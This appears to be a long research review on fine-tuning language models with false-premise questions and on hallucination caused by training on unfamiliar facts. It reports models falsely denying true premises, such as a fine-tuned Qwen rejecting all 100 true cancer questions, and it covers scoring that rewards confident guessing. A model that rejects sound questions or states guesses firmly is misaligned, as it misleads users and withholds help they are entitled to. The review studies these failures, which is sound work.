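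The other safeguard is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that the makers insert into every file. Because the sequence should occur nowhere else, developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. They can also use it to detect a leak after training, because a model that can complete the string from its first few characters has very probably trained on text that contained it.

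Canary strings work only when developers filter for them, and they are easy to lose. Someone who copies twenty questions into a blog post will rarely copy the string too, and the filter would also miss a translation or paraphrase of the questions. A model's failure to complete the string is therefore weak evidence that it never saw the questions.

### What closed developers disclose

Anthropic describes its training data in all three system cards, from June, July and September 2026, as a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic doesn't name individual datasets in that description, so the public datasets could include FalseQA and CREPE, and the synthetic data could include newly written false-premise questions. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training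 data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Anthropic says its crawler follows websites' instructions about which pages it may visit and doesn't access pages that require a password or login. It could still collect an openly posted CSV file unless the website had asked crawlers to stay away. Anthropic says its filtering methods include removing duplicates and classifying documents, but it doesn't say whether it searches for canary strings or removes known benchmarks.

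Anthropic's own false-premise test shows that the company has such questions and cares about the result, but not that it trains on similar ones. If it does, outsiders can't check whether the error rate in that private data is higher or lower than in the public datasets. FutureHouse could find the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because the questions and answers were public.

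## What happened when models were trained on false-premise questions?

Fine-tuning on false-premise questions makes models catch many more false premises, but it can also make them reject true ones. In an extreme case from 2026, a model fine-tuned on Cancer-Myth claimed to find a false premise in all 100 test questions that had none. Doctors had checked the cancer questions in its training data, so a model can learn to reject true premises even without wrong labels.

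### FalseQA: more corrections and more false denials

Hu and colleagues ran their training experiments in 2023, on models much weaker than today's. The largest was MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, its answers pointed out only 8.7% of the false premises in FalseQA.

The researchers trained the model to start each reply with a verdict, either "tricky question" or "true question", and then to explain what was wrong with the question or answer it. A two-word verdict would normally count for little in training next to a full sentence of explanation, so they scored the verdict separately and gave it the same weight as the rest of the reply.

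To find out how this training affected answers to ordinary questions, they tested the model on ARC-DA, a set of school science questions with free-text answers. The table gives averages over three runs. Answer quality is the ROUGE-L score, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, out of 100.

| Training of MACAW-11B | False premises recognised | ARC-DA questions called tricky | ARC-DA answer quality |
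|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 54.5 |
| 256 question pairs | 81.3% | 23.9% | 24.2 |
| 256 pairs with data replay | 72.1% | 1.8% | 30.6 |
| All 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 12.6% | 32.2 |
| All 1,187 pairs with data replay | 85.6% | 1.4% | 48.6 |

After training on 256 pairs, the model detected most false premises but also labelled nearly a quarter of the ordinary questions tricky. That rate depended heavily on chance, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points between runs.

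Training on all the pairs roughly halved the rate of false denials for MACAW-11B. But for OPT-2.7B, a smaller model from Meta, the rate rose from 19.9% with 256 pairs to 33.2% with the full set, so adding more data of the same kind does not reliably reduce false denials.

The false denials explain only part of the loss in answer quality. If every question the model called tricky had scored zero and the rest had kept their old quality, the score would have fallen from 54.5 to about 41, not to 24.2. The model must also have answered the remaining questions differently. Some of this may be a change of style, since the answers in FalseQA average about ten words and ROUGE-L gives a full sentence a lower score when the reference answer is a short phrase.

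### Data replay

Hu and colleagues reduced the side effects with data replay, which mixes ordinary questions into the fine-tuning. It worked as follows.

1. They took a small batch of FalseQA questions, four at a time for MACAW-11B.
2. They added a batch of ARC-DA questions with their normal answers.
3. They adjusted the model on both batches together. A change that improved the handling of false premises but spoiled ordinary answers now raised the training error.
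4. They kept the same ARC-DA questions for 30 rounds before replacing them, in order to use as few as possible.

Adding only 20 ordinary questions to the run with 256 pairs cut MACAW-11B's false denials on ARC-DA from 23.9% to 1.8%. Adding 80 to the run with the full set cut them from 12.6% to 1.4% and restored most of the lost answer quality. The ordinary questions also reduced the gain on false premises, by about three points with the full set and nine points in the smaller run.

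Replay reduced false denials much less on the true-premise questions in FalseQA itself. The false denial rate fell from about 23% to 16% with 256 pairs, and from about 15% to 12% with the full set. These rates are calculated from the published overall accuracy and share of false premises recognised, using the fact that true-premise questions make up half of the test set.

One explanation is that the model learned to answer questions that look like ARC-DA without getting much better at judging premises. But the true-premise questions in FalseQA are also harder to judge, because each differs only slightly from a false-premise question, so style and subject offer few clues.

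Even after replay with the full set, the model called six ARC-DA questions tricky in all three runs. Hu and colleagues consider these questions reasonable to dispute. That is fair for one about why volcanoes are considered constructive, since people usually think of them as destructive. But the model was wrong to dispute "Which planet is fourth from the Sun in our solar system?", to which it replied, "The fourth planet from the Sun is the Moon." It also denied that sprouting plants can grow in response to gravity, although their roots do.

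### Testing both kinds of question

Wang and colleagues examined the trade-off between catching false premises and accepting true ones across many more methods. They used four datasets: CREPE, (QA)2, the single-hop half of Syn-(QA)2, and Cancer-Myth. They couldn't use FalseQA because it doesn't list each question's premise separately, which their scoring required.

They tested Gemini 3 Flash and four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, giving them different amounts of outside evidence. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the replies on the two scales from 1 to 5, after they compared its grading with that of human graders. On either scale, a reply gets a 3 if it expresses uncertainty about the premise without accepting or rejecting it, and an unreadable reply gets a 0.

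The methods they compared fall into six groups.

- **Direct answering.** The model simply answers the question.
- **Warnings and verdicts.** The prompt tells the model to look for errors first, or the model decides whether the question has a false assumption and then replies accordingly.
- **Fact-checking.** The model lists the question's premises, judges each one and writes a reply based on the judgements.
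- **Prompt optimisation.** A program called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions to raise the score.
- **Disabling attention heads.** Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between words, and some of them can be switched off while it answers.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on false-premise and true-premise questions.

The results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, without outside evidence, show how large the trade-off can be.

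| Method | False-premise questions scored 5 | True-premise questions scored 5 | True-premise questions scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 29% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt optimised on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 1% |
| Warning in the prompt | 54% | 55% | 11% |
| Listing and fact-checking premises | 57% | 63% | 12% |
| Verdict first, then reply | 92% | 5% | 94% |
| Prompt optimised on false-premise questions only | 97% | 21% | 15% |

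Direct answering was the best method for true premises and the worst for false ones. Asking for a verdict on the premise first nearly reversed this pattern. When Gemini could search the web before giving its verdict, it again accepted almost all the true premises, but full corrections of false ones dropped to 28%, about the same as with direct answering.

The size of the trade-off varies by method. The prompt optimised on both kinds of question gained 21 points on false premises and lost only 4 on true ones.

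Disabling attention heads made little difference. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that a few heads in Llama 2 concentrate on the false detail in a question and interfere with the model's recall of the correct fact. Constraining about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20 points in their tests. When Wang and colleagues disabled the reported heads in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, it still corrected almost no false premises in Cancer-Myth, though it didn't start denying true ones either. The heads may function differently in Qwen than in Llama 2.

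### The model that denied every true premise

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only Qwen2.5-7B and used only two of the datasets, leaving out (QA)2 and Syn-(QA)2 because these were too small and lacked reference answers for their true-premise questions. They followed the FalseQA recipe, including the ARC-DA questions meant to preserve the model's ability to answer ordinary questions. They trained the model for three passes through the data with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

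| Qwen2.5-7B | False-premise questions scored 5 | False-premise questions scored 1 | True-premise questions scored 5 | True-premise questions scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, before training | 1% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Cancer-Myth, after training | 62% | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| CREPE, before training | 20% | 65% | 97% | 1% |
| CREPE, after training | 13% | 68% | 92% | 4% |

After training on Cancer-Myth, the model fully corrected 62% of false premises, up from 1%. But it also denied the premise of all 100 true-premise questions, which it had answered normally before training. Testing on false-premise questions alone would have shown only the improvement.

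The fine-tuned model still rejected every true premise when given outside evidence, whether four relevant passages or all available passages. With four, it fully corrected 74% of false premises. With all of them, it scored 1, the lowest score, on 82% of the false-premise questions. It may have kept objecting to every question but often objected to the wrong thing, which earns a 1.

The composition of the training data probably caused this. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its true-premise questions, so Wang and colleagues took only false-premise questions from it and drew the true-premise examples from ARC-DA, which covers general science. Every question about cancer therefore had a false premise. A model could fit this data perfectly with the rule "if the question is about cancer, deny the premise", without judging whether a premise was true.

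Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting the example replies, so it does not favour checking facts over recognising a topic if both lead to the same replies. The rule fails only on cancer questions with true premises, and the training included none. Replaying science questions could not correct the rule, because it trained the model to answer science questions normally without changing how it answered cancer questions.

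The CREPE run fits this explanation. All the questions in CREPE come from the same Reddit forum, so topic and style are poor guides to the label. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested this with a simple classifier that looked only at the words in a question. On CREPE, it had a 59% chance of ranking a random false-premise question above a random sound one, where guessing gives 50%. On SelfAware, a dataset that takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, the figure was 87%. Without an easy shortcut, Qwen2.5-7B learned little from CREPE. Its false denials rose only from 1% to 4%, and its full corrections fell from 20% to 13%.

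The two runs differ in other ways too. The CREPE training portion had 2,533 true-premise questions and 905 false-premise ones, so denial was the less common reply, which may have made the model less prone to it. The difficulty of the cancer test questions may also have contributed, since language models had originally proposed the true-premise ones as false-premise questions. Difficulty alone can't explain the result, because the same model answered all of them normally before training. Wang and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would add true-premise cancer questions with good answers to the training data and leave everything else unchanged.

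In another experiment, a model got better at finding false premises without denying more true ones. Li and colleagues used the same automated process to generate true-premise and false-premise questions about images, so a question's subject could not reveal which kind it was. After training, the share of questions that their model judged correctly rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. Of the premises it called false, 86.2% were false, up from 84.0%.

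These scores imply that the model recognised about 70% of false premises after training, compared with 64% before, and wrongly rejected about 11% of true ones, compared with 12%. The gain is modest, and Li and colleagues don't make clear what unit their margins of error are in. If they are fractions, the margins are three to five percentage points, and the ranges before and after training overlap. The test questions also came from the same process as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat questions from elsewhere. Still, it is evidence that training on false premises need not make a model wrongly reject many more true ones when the true-premise examples match the false ones.

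### The same shift without training

Models can start denying more true premises even when nobody changes their weights. GEPA starts with a plain prompt, grades the model's answers, has a language model comment on the failures, and uses those comments to rewrite the prompt. It keeps the best versions and repeats these steps until it reaches a limit, which Wang and colleagues set at 500 evaluation calls.

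In a test of Gemini 3 Flash on Syn-(QA)2, using GEPA to optimise the prompt on false-premise questions alone raised full corrections from 76% to 95%, but it also raised outright false denials from 8% to 34%. Optimising on both true-premise and false-premise questions still gave 28% false denials. Only the instructions had changed, so the model already had the tendency to deny, and a goal that rewarded catching false premises was enough to bring it out.

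Including true-premise questions in the optimisation helped far more on Cancer-Myth, where outright denials stayed at 1%. But it doesn't always work there. Zhu and colleagues' optimised prompt came from a mix of medical benchmarks that included sound cancer questions, yet it caused false alarms on 41% of those questions. The precautionary prompts also lowered scores on other medical benchmarks by an average of 10% relative to the originals.

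Wang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to weak fact-checking. They gave untrained models one premise at a time and asked whether it was true or false. On Syn-(QA)2, without outside sources, the four open models rejected 92% to 98% of the false premises but accepted only 9% to 26% of the true ones. A model that rejected every premise would show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 74% of the true premises, and web search raised this only to 76%.

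Even Gemini had trouble with the cancer premises. Without sources, it accepted only 38 of the 116 true ones, and the number fell to 25 when it reasoned before answering. A version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine also had trouble, accepting 36.

How often a model objects also depends on how researchers ask. Wagner found that Qwen2.5-7B, asked directly whether CREPE questions were sound, mostly said yes, giving an average score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with false premises. But when instructed to check premises while answering, a model challenged sound and false premises alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. The models distinguished the two kinds of question poorly with either wording.

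The models' internal states contained more information about whether a premise was false than their replies did. Wagner trained a simple classifier on these states and gave the premise-checking instruction only when the classifier detected a likely false premise. This tripled the share of challenges that were justified. Models may therefore be able to judge premises better without becoming more sceptical in general.

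Models sometimes reject true premises even without a warning or special training. On the true-premise questions in Syn-(QA)2, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly identified a false premise in 36% and OLMo 3 7B in 53%. Many of these questions are about obscure facts, which suggests that the models treat unfamiliar claims as false. Training on unfamiliar facts could also cause errors.

### What the trade-off costs in ordinary use

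A method that helps with false-premise questions can still make a model worse overall, because most questions have true premises. Wang and colleagues therefore weighted the average scores by their estimate that 13% of questions in ordinary use have a false premise:

Expected score = 0.13 × (average on false-premise questions) + 0.87 × (average on true-premise questions)

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.09 on the false-premise questions in Cancer-Myth and 5.00 on the true-premise ones. After training, the averages were 4.34 and 1.00.

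- Before training: 0.13 × 1.09 + 0.87 × 5.00 = 4.49
- After training: 0.13 × 4.34 + 0.87 × 1.00 = 1.43

The large gain on a small share of questions does not make up for the loss on the rest. The trained model would have the higher expected score only if more than about 55% of questions had false premises. In Cancer-Myth, about 80% do. At that share, the trained model would score 3.7 and the untrained one 1.9. A developer who looked only at the average over the whole dataset would therefore conclude that the training had worked.

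By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-7B's expected score is about 4.5 before training on CREPE and 4.4 after. For Gemini 3 Flash on Syn-(QA)2, the prompt optimised on false-premise questions lowers the expected score from 4.6 to 3.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that direct answering is the best method under this weighting, but it has no advantage in at least one case. On Cancer-Myth without outside evidence, it scores 4.63, practically the same as the 4.65 for the prompt optimised on both kinds of question.

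The figure of 1.43 would apply to general use only if the fine-tuned model denied every true premise a user might ask about, but the test covered only cancer questions. If the model learned a rule about cancer, it may still answer questions about cooking or history normally.

The calculation also treats losing a point on one scale as just as harmful as losing a point on the other. In medicine, missing a false premise can be the worse error, for instance when a patient wrongly believes that no treatment exists. But some true-premise questions in Cancer-Myth report a doctor's recommendation, and a model that denies it could lead a patient to distrust sound advice.

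### False denials, confidence and wrong labels

A false denial is a false statement, so this kind of training can produce new falsehoods from correctly labelled data. The explanation given with the denial may add another falsehood, as when MACAW-11B put the Moon fourth from the Sun. A justified objection can also come with a wrong correction. When asked what material the camera was made of in 1350, the same model rightly rejected the premise but stated that "the camera obscura was invented in 1839." The human annotator had given 1839 as the date of the camera, but the camera obscura, a dark room or box that projects an image through a small hole, is centuries older.

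These replies contain no hedges, and the scores of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B suggest similarly firm wording. All 100 of its replies to true-premise cancer questions got a 1, for alleging a false premise or refusing to answer because of one, rather than a 3, for expressing uncertainty. The scores are only a rough measure of how confident the wording is, because the scale doesn't record phrases such as "I think" and a reply can also get a 1 for strongly implying that the premise is false.

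Neither Hu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured confidence directly. They didn't compare the probabilities the models assigned to false statements before and after training, or check whether the models repeated a false denial when asked again.

Yuan and colleagues measured uncertainty on false-premise questions in Llama 2 models that they had not fine-tuned for such questions. The models were less certain when they accepted a false premise than when they answered correctly, and for the larger model, one measure of uncertainty separated the two cases very well. That measure groups answers by whether they are correct, so it can be computed only when the right answer is already known. Fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken this difference, but none of these studies tested which.

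The studies also didn't vary the number of wrong labels. FalseQA and CREPE contain some annotation errors, but these were the same for every model trained on a given dataset, so the results can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of training on false-premise questions.

In the Cancer-Myth run, a moderate number of wrong labels might not have shown up in the scores. If 5% of the 383 training questions labeled false-premise, about 19, had been mislabeled, the model would still have been trained to deny the premise of every cancer question. It already denied the premise in every true-premise test question, so the false denial rate could not have risen.

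## Does training on facts a model does not know teach it to make things up?

Several teams have found that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not already know, even accurate ones, makes it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. They disagree about why. The training may teach the model to answer without grounds, or it may damage the model's memory of other facts.

### The argument

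Gao pointed out in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that the writer of a fine-tuning example may know things the model doesn't. When an expert writes a firm answer using information the model lacks, the model can imitate the expert only by guessing, and it states the guess just as firmly, so a reader can't tell that it guessed. A model that imitates someone less knowledgeable than itself can also learn to appear less sure than it could be.

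John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case in a 2023 talk. In his example, as The Decoder reports it, a model is trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model saw this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to state what it knows. If it didn't, the same correct answer teaches it to give a name even when it doesn't know the answer. The people who write the examples usually can't tell whether the model has already seen the fact.

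Schulman also wanted fine-tuning data to include replies that challenge a premise, admit an error or express uncertainty. He thought such examples could teach a model how to do these things but not when, and he looked to reinforcement learning to teach it when. The false denials that followed training on FalseQA and Cancer-Myth fit that prediction.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, gives the argument in more detail. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorise that question and answer, which does little harm. But fine-tuning is meant to make the model generalise, and here it would learn to make things up more generally. Some readers objected in the comments that a model would just learn the new fact if training changed all of its weights, as it does in pretraining. Another noted that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models fine-tuned on examples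 hallucinated less than the original ones, and asked for evidence.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The evidence came from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions generated from Wikidata. To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question in ten prompts, each containing a different set of four sample questions and answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 more drawn with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

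| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, random answers sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
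| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size. The datasets had only correct answers but different shares of facts the model did not know. In one condition, training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the data. In the other, it continued for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

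The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to its accuracy. After 50 training passes, the unknown facts clearly lowered its accuracy, in proportion to their share of the data.

Datasets built from a single category show the size of the effect. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly, and none of those questions appeared in training.

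| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong. Before fine-tuning, its top answer to each of these questions had been right every time.

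Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a straight-line formula, fitted to results from all the mixtures after each pass:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ size of dataset) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ size of dataset)

Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the dataset therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar formula, with smaller effects, held for seven kinds of fact that were not in the training data. Learning where obscure places are could thus make the model worse at naming the founder of an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers it had no basis for.

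These results deal with both objections from Goldberg's readers. PaLM 2-S did learn the new facts, and the harm appeared as it learned them. Fine-tuning can also reduce hallucination at first and increase it later, so the InstructGPT result doesn't contradict the argument. But the experiment used only one model and very short answers, and it counted wrong answers without measuring how confident the model was in them.

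### What a model falls back on

Gekhman and colleagues mostly observed the model losing facts it had known. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead investigated how a model responds to questions it never could answer.

Kang and colleagues argue that a model that can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question can still reduce its training error by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. They call the result an intelligent "blind guess". They predicted that a model would fall back on it whenever a user asked about something unfamiliar.

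They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while those to familiar questions were still spread evenly over all four letters. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the first set approached an even spread over the four letters, and those of the model trained on the second approached an even split between B and C.

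They then trained three models on TriviaQA, the older trivia set.

- With the correct answer on every training question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly replied "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" replies placed at random, it said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar.

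Hedged targets therefore produce hedging where it is needed only if they are attached to the questions the model can't answer.

Training of this kind can also make a model word its answers firmly while it remains uncertain. In the multiple-choice result, the model trained on evenly spread answers gave each letter a probability of about 25% on a very unfamiliar question, which is as unsure as it could be. But if it picks one of those letters, the user sees an answer with no hedge.

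### A habit or a damaged memory?

The loss of known facts may have a different cause from the blind guess. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts outside the training data peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The larger models showed the same pattern.

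Kaplan and colleagues then tested the habit explanation, which predicts that training on any unfamiliar fact should teach a model to answer without grounds, whatever name the fact is about. They trained the model on invented facts, some about plausible names such as "Bergadena", a made-up city in Greece, and others about random strings such as "Loc_fcfb42". Facts about the plausible names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, including errors about real cities such as Milan. Facts about the random strings caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them.

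This is strong evidence that interference in memory causes most of the forgetting. A model stores similar names in overlapping ways, so a new fact about one can overwrite an old fact about another. Interference could also explain the 2024 result, which Gekhman had attributed to a learned habit. But Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model had previously answered correctly, so their test doesn't show what the model learns to do with questions it never could answer, and Kang's results for those questions still stand.

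Overconfidence can also appear before any fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. If a person was not in the training data, a model should give each birthplace a probability that matches how common it is. The models did this at first, but as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, they made confident wrong predictions about people who were not in the training data. They were still less confident about these people than about those in the training data.

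When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned these models on new people, knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, well before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies back in meant the models had forgotten less by the end, but it didn't prevent the early collapse. Of these experiments, only this one directly measured overconfidence in the model's probabilities. But the models were tiny (44 million parameters in the default version) and were trained only on invented biographies.

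The effect of new facts depends on their type as well as their number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also used invented people. They gave a Qwen model some of the facts in additional pretraining, so they knew exactly which were familiar to it, and then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, majors and universities. When every fact of one type in the fine-tuning data was new, accuracy on familiar facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other types and on real questions from Wikidata.

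When the training data kept some familiar facts of the affected type, the damage grew slowly until new facts dominated. Without those familiar facts, even a small number of new ones did severe harm. A few hundred examples on a wholly unfamiliar subject could therefore be worse than the same number spread over subjects the model partly knows. These runs lasted only three passes through the data, so keeping training short does not necessarily prevent the damage.

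The teams disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name when answering, and that errors increased as this attention declined. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns were very stable and traced the damage to the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues' results support the feed-forward explanation, since training only those layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model, while training only the attention layers caused little.

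### Why guessing pays

Models can learn to guess even without unfamiliar facts in their fine-tuning data. Kalai and colleagues first consider pretraining. Their proof turns a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and an error otherwise. Under their conditions, the share of errors in the model's output is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate.

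Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it has rarely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it is unsure, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare a model that admits when it is unsure with an otherwise identical one that always guesses, and the guesser scores higher. Developers who select or train models for these scores therefore favour guessing.

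Kang and colleagues got a model to either guess or abstain on unfamiliar questions by changing the reward in reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed, since any chance of being right made guessing the better choice. It abstained when "I don't know" scored zero, where a guess has a higher expected score than abstaining only if it is more than 60% likely to be right (2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0). Kalai and colleagues favour similar scoring, with a point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a penalty for an error.

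The scales that Wang and colleagues use for false-premise questions don't reward doubt either. Suppose a model thinks a premise is false with probability *p*. Denying the premise scores 5 if it is false and 1 if it is true, which averages 1 + 4*p*. Accepting it averages 5 − 4*p*, and expressing uncertainty always scores 3. All three average 3 when *p* is 0.5. At any other value, the firm reply that is more likely to be right has the highest average. The scales are still useful for comparing methods, but training a model to maximise its score on them would teach it to give firm answers even when it is unsure.

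### Remedies and their costs

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy, and it worked for Gekhman and colleagues. They warn that it may work less well when a model trains on many tasks at once, because each task has its own best stopping point.

The researchers also tested a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% of all the questions when it was trained on the original answers. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all the questions, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. After 50 passes through the training data, accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8%.

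Removing unfamiliar claims is harder in long replies, because they are mixed with familiar ones. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed such claims from 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and used to fine-tune Qwen 3 4B. Before fine-tuning, they split each reply into single claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim and had the model answer each question twice. If the model couldn't recall a claim consistently, they rewrote the reply without that claim, or replaced the reply with a refusal if too little remained. About a fifth of the factual claims failed the test, so unfamiliar facts are common even in ordinary fine-tuning data.

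They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | about 9,000 |
| Claims with low probability removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | about 6,100 |
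| Claims the model couldn't recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | about 2,000 |

The strict filter removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones, and the model refused half the requests. Most of the requests it refused were about people for whom the ordinary model made things up. An earlier team's milder filter removed about a third of the unsupported claims with almost no downside. Training the model on its own unedited answers didn't help, because those answers also contained errors.

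Other methods change the training procedure. *PRISM* (2026) says the usual procedure treats each training answer as the only correct one, which pushes models towards "confident reproduction" of answers beyond their reliable knowledge. It lists softer targets, which leave some probability for other answers, as one remedy for overconfidence. Dang and colleagues added a small amount of familiar material near the end of training, which restored attention to names and removed much of the damage.

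Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and penalised the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities while it learned the new facts. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new ones. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned 1% of the new ones.

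Both methods also worked when the model was trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Standard fine-tuning reduced accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9. The model was somewhat worse at following instructions after attention-only training than after standard fine-tuning.

Self-distillation protects what the model knows but still lets it learn new facts, so with mislabelled data it would probably also let the model learn a wrong label about an obscure person. Attention-only training should mostly prevent that.

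### Unfamiliar denials in false-premise data

None of these experiments trained a model on false-premise questions, so applying their results to such data is an inference. A correct denial can be a fact the model does not know. Suppose a training reply states that two minor officials are not related. If the model knows nothing about their families, it has no grounds for the denial, whether or not the denial is correct. The wording is the same in either case, and it trains the model equally towards firm denial. With a famous family, the model may have some grounds, because it may know the relatives well enough to notice that the person named is not among them.

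Unfamiliar facts probably far outnumber wrong labels. If 36% of the single-hop pairs in Syn-(QA)2 were unknown to a model, as in Gekhman and colleagues' Wikidata questions, that would be about 420 of the 1,165 pairs. The assumed 5% miss rate in checking would leave only about 41 wrong labels. The unfamiliar share could be higher, since Daswani and colleagues wanted obscure facts, or lower for newer models that know more. If the worry is a habit of unfounded denial, correcting every label would therefore remove only a small part of the cause.

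One of Kang and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this. They trained models to judge whether answers were correct, using data in which all the unfamiliar answers were incorrect. The models then tended to judge unfamiliar answers as incorrect, whether or not they were, and tended to judge them as correct when all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct. A false-premise dataset in which unfamiliar claims are usually false should similarly teach a model to judge unfamiliar claims as false.

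Paired datasets should reduce this bias, because each false premise has a true counterpart about equally obscure things. By Kang's account, a model trained on them would deny unfamiliar premises about half the time and accept them the other half. It would still wrongly deny many unfamiliar true premises, and in firm words. FalseQA's two opening verdicts, for instance, express no doubt.

Unfamiliar facts can't explain every false denial, though. Many FalseQA questions rest on everyday knowledge, yet training on them produced false denials too.

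If interference in memory is the main problem, the model would instead forget facts about real people whose names resemble those in the training data, and it might not deny more premises. The name swaps in Syn-(QA)2 could add to this forgetting, although they matched people by their properties and not by the spelling of their names.

The "I don't know" results suggest a third kind of reply for false-premise training, such as "I can't confirm that they are related". Developers would have to pair it with premises the model can't judge, since hedges placed at random didn't make Kang's model any more selective. The model would probably make fewer outright corrections as a result. One set of these replies also wouldn't suit every model, because each model knows different facts. A developer would have to test the model on every premise first, which would take about 616,000 answers for the 3,624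 questions in Syn-(QA)2, at 170 answers per question.

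## Can a model learn a falsehood from a text that corrects it?

A correctly labelled false-premise question still exposes the model to a falsehood, and the model may learn the falsehood without learning the correction. In experiments from 2026, models fine-tuned on thousands of texts that told a false story and warned that it was false came to treat the story as true. The effect almost disappeared when the texts denied the claim within the sentence itself, which is closer to how most corrections in false-premise datasets are worded.

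### Believing a story labelled as false

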